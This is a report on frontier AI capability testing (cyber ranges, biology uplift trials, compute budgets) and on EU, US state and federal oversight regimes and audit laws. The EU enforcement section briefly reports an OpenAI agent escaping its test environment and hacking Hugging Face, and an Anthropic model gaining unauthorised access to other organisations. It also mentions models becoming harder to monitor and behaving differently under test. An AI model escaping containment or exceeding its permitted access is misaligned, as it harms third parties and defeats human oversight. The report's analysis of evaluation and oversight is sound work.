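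AISI has the same problem with its cyber tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so its estimated horizon has a very wide upper range. Without the cap, AISI cannot calculate horizons for the newest models.

Evaluators can add harder tasks, as METR (2026) did in January. Its estimate of the long-run trend stayed the same, with time horizons doubling about every 196 days. But the larger set was already too easy by May, and adding longer tasks is slow because evaluators have to time people on work that takes weeks.

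### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and direct the model themselves, following up whatever looks promising. They can find a danger that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. But another team might find something else, and it is hard to know how much the specialists would have managed without the model unless there is a comparison group.

Some evaluators therefore add a controlled comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One study combined an expert red team with a controlled trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and found uplift of 2.53 times with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. It reported only these ratios, with no statistical test, so the gap between the two models may be partly due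 to chance. A 2024 study randomly assigned 15 red teams to use the web with or without a language model and found no significant difference, but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large effect.

### Uplift studies

Trials like RAND's, which compare people with and without AI, are called uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. Two studies of novices in biology show how much these details matter.

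*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Half had leading AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

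Three of the laboratory tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). However, people with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

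So few people finished the core sequence that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on it. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent. Still, about 95 per cent of the people with AI failed to finish, which is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not make most beginners competent in eight weeks.

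The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. Writing for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One possible explanation is that the trial measured the model and its user together. Some 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. In the on-screen study, models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so those novices also got less from the models than they could have. Experienced users might have gained more in the laboratory. Newer models might also help more, and developers released four frontier models while the trial was running.

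### Realistic environments

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Counting steps helps to separate models when few or none finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

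AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the test range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

A whole attack also tests how well a model links steps together, which isolated tasks do not. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, although Mythos Preview did better on the full range. Neither gap is large, but an overseer should not assume that the model that is better at single steps is also better at linking them.

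The UK AI Security Institute came closer to real conditions when it tested models on a staging copy of its own research platform. For two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several frontier models to look for configuration errors, and they found and fixed several real ones. Finding real faults is better evidence of usefulness than finding planted ones. However, nobody knew how many faults the platform contained, so nobody could calculate what share the models had missed. The exercise also tested skilled staff defending a system they knew, which is a very different task from a novice attacking someone else's.

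### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

A model that completes an attack can do so under the conditions of the test, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or a small budget. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version could have done it with more help, but an overseer who had cleared "Mythos Preview" by name after the first result would have been wrong about the later version.

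Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure that a model lacks a capability, but weaker than they appear. If a model succeeds at a rate *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^50, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 5.8 per cent. After 50 failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 6 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding within 12 attempts. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would fail every attempt in about three out of five 50-attempt tests.

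The bound is looser if the 50 tries are ten runs on each of five tasks. A model may always fail one task and always pass another of similar length, as GPT-5's results show. In the extreme case, every run of a given task has the same result, so the evaluator has only five observations. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can do is then about 45 per cent.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because an exam can include only a limited number of tasks. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam solved at least one prompt in all 136 families, a score of 100 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of 97.3 to 100 per cent.

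These calculations hold only for tasks like the ones tested, at the level of elicitation used. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Fifty runs capped at 10 million tokens would almost certainly all have failed, and an evaluator would have calculated a success rate below 6 per cent. But with 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded in 30 per cent of its runs.

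### How results depend on the computing budget

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats capability as rising with the computing budget. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80 per cent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last.

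More computing helps on some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
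| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets raised scores on the two software benchmarks only a little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, at least with the methods tested.

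Scores also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. Unlike a patient asking about symptoms, an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so a cyber test without such feedback may understate the danger.

More computation can also make a model more consistent at tasks it can already do. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum, the share of families it answered correctly in all 16 attempts rose from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent. Its chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 attempts was near 100 per cent at both settings.

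In *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Caparelli Piochi points out that if a developer tests a model at one budget and customers later run it at a higher one, the safety assessment no longer describes the system in use. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a cyber agent that scores below the danger threshold at a standard budget, but keeps probing a target and looking up newly disclosed flaws once a customer deploys it with web access. AISI's measurements show that the underlying effect is real.

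Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available per call and run their dangerous-capability tests at that level. This would improve on testing at a low default, but a per-call limit does not cap the total reasoning on a task, since an agent can make hundreds of calls. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also set the budget as high as their computing resources allow.

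AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra computing stops helping models complete harder tasks. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so its result is a lower bound on what it can do. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version had levelled off by then, completing almost every step on average. AISI used a simple setup, and better tools might still raise that plateau.

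## Which of the two current laws and agreements require

Current law on frontier AI mainly requires developers to produce documents. The EU also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, and its regulator can demand access to run its own tests. In the United States, government testers get access to models only by agreement.

A regulator that receives only the developer's own test scores is still relying on a document, so a duty to test does not by itself give the regulator a performance-based evaluation.

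### What EU developers must write and test

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's design, training, testing and test results, but does not specify which tests to run. The developer must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

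Article 55 adds a duty to test models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

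The article does not specify tasks, a computing budget or a pass mark, and it does not require an outside tester. A developer could run its cyber tests with a token limit too low for the model to finish the harder attacks. The AI Office could object that such testing falls short of the state of the art, but only if it noticed the limit in the file.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail of the EU AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories and calls Meta the most prominent developer that has not signed. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

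Under the Code, the developer of a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a model report before release. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable, how it tested the model and what any outside evaluators found. The developer should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches properly and finds nobody suitable.

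This is the closest EU rules come to a routine capability exercise by outsiders. However, the developer chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office again receives a report. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the Office held on who should qualify as an evaluator.

### The order of the EU's powers

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and Article 93 lets it require changes or take the model off the market. All three took effect on 2 August 2026.

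The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may do so to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The article does not require the Office to ask for documents before investigating systemic risk, and the words "in particular" suggest that it need not wait for an alert either.

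The law therefore puts documents before tests when the AI Office is checking compliance, but not when it is investigating danger. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards, though this could become another round of documents.

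Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. In urgent cases the Commission can act even earlier, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. A developer could therefore lose access to the EU market before anyone outside the company had tested its model.

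Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding documents or refusing access for testing. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for both, which does not match the article. The difference matters because a lower fine for refusing access would give a developer with a dangerous model a reason to keep testers out.

### What access the Commission can demand

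The Implementing Regulation, which sets out how evaluations work, entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation addresses several weaknesses in voluntary testing. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline for access, and may set minimum speeds. Without a minimum speed, a developer could technically comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

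Access may cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. Evaluators may also be allowed to inspect and change the system's state while they use the model, which could help them investigate whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The regulation allows every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and does not limit evaluators to that. Developers must also remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. This presumably includes filters that refuse dangerous requests, when the evaluation is meant to measure what the underlying model can do.

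The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This helps keep the test tasks out of the developer's training data, but it also makes it harder for the developer to check a result it disputes, so the evaluators need to keep good records themselves.

Under the regulation, the Commission decides what access the evaluation needs, whereas METR had to review Anthropic largely on the company's terms.

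The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information, and the developer may object to an appointment in writing.

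The Commission must take a recent contract into account, but it is not an automatic bar. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that build them. The Commission can choose from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement.

### Requests for information, but no announced evaluation

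By 6 December 2026, the Commission had used its power to demand information several times but had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

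The AI Office then turned to two incidents from the summer, which Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

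That finding probably did not satisfy the condition in Article 92, which refers to information gathered under Article 91, so the Office next asked for more documents. It wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

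These are sensible things to ask in writing, because testing today's model could not show how often earlier models had escaped. A test could, however, check whether a model can still escape an environment its developer now describes as secure.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines. The Commission could open one without having begun testing, because the regulation does not require an evaluation first.

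There is also a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' internal testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be able to examine a released model but not a stronger one that the developer is still testing internally.

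In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to gain the ability to check claims about test results and computing power.

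That would take more people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen told a member of parliament the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that will use the new powers. The two counts may come from different dates or include different staff, but either is small for the job. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered only one aspect of one company, while the AI Office must read files from every large developer.

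Hiring experts would help, though Christoph says the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's own staff. He cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers publishing documents about their models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They have 15 days to report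 a critical safety incident to the state.

The law does not prescribe any test, but a developer that promises in its framework to run a particular cyber exercise has to run it. Developers that promise less therefore have to do less. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and the release report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all. The state attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law gives no agency the right to test a model.

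New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Under this shorter deadline, the state would learn of incidents sooner, but the deadline would not help it find a dangerous capability before an incident.

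Illinois adds an outside check. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. (New York City already requires audits of some hiring software, a much narrower matter.)

An annual audit need not involve testing models. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help a novice attack a company network. An auditor checking adherence could confirm that the test took place before release by reading the test logs and interviewing the engineers. The developer would have kept its promise even if the test was too easy. To find out what the model can do, the auditor would have to judge the quality of the test and perhaps run a better one.

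Auditing adherence is still useful because an auditor with access to internal records could find that a developer skipped a promised test or ignored its result, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But passing such an audit would be evidence about the developer's conduct more than about the model's abilities.

### The White House Accord

The main federal agreement on audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

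The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

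A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The auditor has no set date to finish, and may be in place a month before the minimum standards are. The companies write those standards themselves, so an auditor who only checks compliance with them could approve a weak set of controls.

The Accord calls for outsiders to assess whether the controls work. An auditor could do this by attacking a company's filters and counting how many dangerous requests get through, or by reading the company's own test report and asking who approved it. The December commitments do not specify which method the auditor should use or how much access the company must give.

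Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks, and customers might still read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

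Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that require accredited auditors. An auditor from another such firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and says openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The gaps they identify are real, but their interests are a reason to be cautious about the remedies they propose, such as accreditation, which could keep out capable technical evaluators who are not audit firms.

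### Testing by agreement with the US government

The US government tests frontier models before release under separate voluntary agreements, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release.

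EY describes the executive order that followed as formalising the opportunity for such reviews. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but prevents outside researchers from checking whether they are valid.

Unlike the three state laws, these agreements let the government watch a model perform before the public can use it. But a developer can decline to take part, and may be most tempted to do so when it expects a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation for early access. Governments could in principle make exercises compulsory. EU financial rules already require some banks to undergo simulated attacks.

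| Regime | What the developer must write | What must be tested | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary | No particular test | AI Office, through documents and, if these are insufficient, its own evaluation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (systemic risk) | Records of tests, incident reports | The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission, with access to the model |
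| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety framework, model report before release | The developer tests, usually alongside outside evaluators | Evaluators chosen by the developer, then the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | Whatever the developer's framework promises | State attorney general, with no right to test the model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly what the framework promises | State authorities |
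| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Safety framework and related reports | An audit of adherence would not need new tests | Independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Timetable and minimum standards for safety controls | Left open | Auditor hired by the company, and a board committee |
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | No general filing duty | CAISI can test models before release | CAISI, on agreed terms |

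## How organisations respond when documents are the target

Most of these laws and agreements call for a company to have the right documents, which gives it a reason to improve the documents whether or not it improves its systems. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once rewards or penalties depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical relationship a central bank had only watched tended to break down once the bank tried to use it to guide policy.

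This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 80 per cent of the careful ones and 20 per cent of the careless ones choose to publish a detailed safety policy. An overseer who finds such a policy can be 80 per cent confident that the developer is careful. If a law then requires every developer to publish one and they all comply, the overseer learns nothing from a policy's existence, and confidence falls back to 50 per cent. The overseer can still learn from what each policy contains, at least until developers work out what satisfies reviewers.

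The law may still be worth having if writing a policy makes some careless developers more careful in the rest of their work.

### Paperwork and testing compete for hours

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured task gets more of it done. But if the tasks compete for the employee's time or attention, the payment also draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure poorly. An employer who cares about both kinds of task may do better to pay a flat wage.

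In a simplified version of the model, effort can shift abruptly. A safety team has 100 hours. It values an hour of safety testing at 0.6 and an hour of paperwork at 0.5, so it spends all its time testing. A regulator then adds a compliance reward of 0.3 per hour of paperwork, which raises the value of that hour to 0.8. The team moves all 100 hours to paperwork and stops testing, yet it appears to have improved if the regulator sees only the paperwork. The reward has no effect below 0.1, and above that it moves all 100 hours.

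The result is this extreme because every hour of testing is equally valuable. More realistically, a team runs its most useful tests first. If the first hour of testing is worth 1 and each further hour is worth 0.01 less, the team tests for 50 hours without the reward and 20 hours with it. The team still cuts testing, but it keeps the most valuable tests.

The example also assumes a fixed number of hours. A developer could instead hire compliance staff to do the paperwork without taking up the testers' time. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The drawback for an overseer is that the people who write the documents may then know little about the work they describe.

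Finally, the regulator in the example rewards paperwork whatever it contains. Suppose instead that it rewards only records of real tests, and that each hour of writing requires four hours of testing. At the original values, those five hours are worth 3.2, or 0.64 an hour, slightly better than testing alone. The team now tests for 80 hours and writes for 20, giving up a fifth of its testing in exchange for records that someone else can check. If the writing also makes each hour of testing more than 25 per cent more useful, for instance because a written plan exposes gaps, the team gets more from 80 hours of testing than it did from 100.

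Paperwork and testing can therefore support each other, but under this arrangement the regulator has to be able to tell records of real tests from records of token ones.

### Formal structure and daily work

Companies also produce documents because other people expect to see them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt departments, job titles and written procedures partly to look legitimate, even when these do not help with the work. When the expected structure fits the work badly, organisations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling, and avoid inspecting the work closely.

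Symbolic compliance is decoupling in response to a rule. A company produces the required policies and records without changing the work they describe. The records can still all be accurate. For example, a developer might set up a risk committee that meets each quarter and keeps honest minutes, while the engineers release models on a schedule the committee never affects.

Coglianese and Crum describe a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona that shows how a safeguard can exist formally and fail in practice. A self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but could not determine what she was or whether their paths would cross. The company had put a person in the car to take over if the software failed, but that person was allegedly watching television on a phone. A reviewer checking the staffing records would have found that the car had a human supervisor.

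Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applies a similar argument to auditing, which spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they often check its internal controls instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by creating the kind of records that auditors can check. Power thought this could go wrong if the audit stayed decoupled from the work, or if it "colonised" the work, so that staff started to prefer whatever left a good record. The multitask model also predicts this shift in preference. A developer's safety team might, for example, choose a benchmark with a clear score over open-ended red-teaming, whose results are harder to summarise.

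Brundage and colleagues want to prevent frontier AI auditing from becoming "a checkbox exercise". They would let auditors choose their own metrics and criteria rather than merely validate the company's preferred approach. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could hold auditors accountable by withdrawing their accreditation. Power's argument suggests that such a body would add little if it read only the auditors' procedures, and that it would need to repeat some of their work.

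### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

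The audits compare selection rates for people of different sexes and races. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if a tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers using the same software could therefore reach different answers about whether they are covered.

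*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked the students' findings and contacted the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

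These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might use no automated tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell which of the others had to, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

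At least one employer changed more than its paperwork. It told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, a change that a count of published audits would not show.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

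Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could be used as evidence in one. The law therefore made publication most expensive for employers whose tools had the worst results. The pattern is consistent with selective publication, but outsiders cannot confirm this because they cannot see the unpublished audits.

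Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all the published audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Of the audits collected, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish some unfavourable results. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

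More seriously, many audits gave little information about how the tools worked in practice. About one report in six used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data. In some cases the auditor had given random scores to made-up applicants. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit tends to make any tool look fair, even a biased one. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that had posted the audit.

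Most audits (83 per cent) also lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, an assumption they considered unlikely. The figure was 28 per cent if these applicants resembled those whose data were known. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" its standards when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

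Few of the faults appeared to come from breaking the rules. An employer could follow the law closely and still publish an audit that revealed almost nothing about its own hiring.

### An overseer that rarely looked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. She added that the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

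The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested whether that silence meant compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, published in December 2025. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

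The department had a formal enforcement workbook but did not use it for these reviews. It had also arranged technical help from the city's technology office but did not use it consistently, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). These are signs of decoupling inside the regulator, since reviewers did not follow the procedures it had.

Both sets of reviewers read documents, so the gap between one problem and 17 shows how much the results depend on careful reading. The gap also supports Brundage and colleagues' idea of a body that checks the auditors, provided it repeats some of the work, as the Comptroller did. But even a careful reading of published audits could not reveal whether the law covered an employer that had published nothing.

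The department has agreed to strengthen its enforcement with interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools, which would add some evidence of how the tools perform. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department, under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. Stricter enforcement would give employers more reason to publish their audits, but also more reason to argue that their tools fall outside the law, so the department will need to check those claims too.

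### Disclosure under a public ranking

A public ranking can influence companies even without fines. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as where training data came from or how much energy training used. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell to 40.69.

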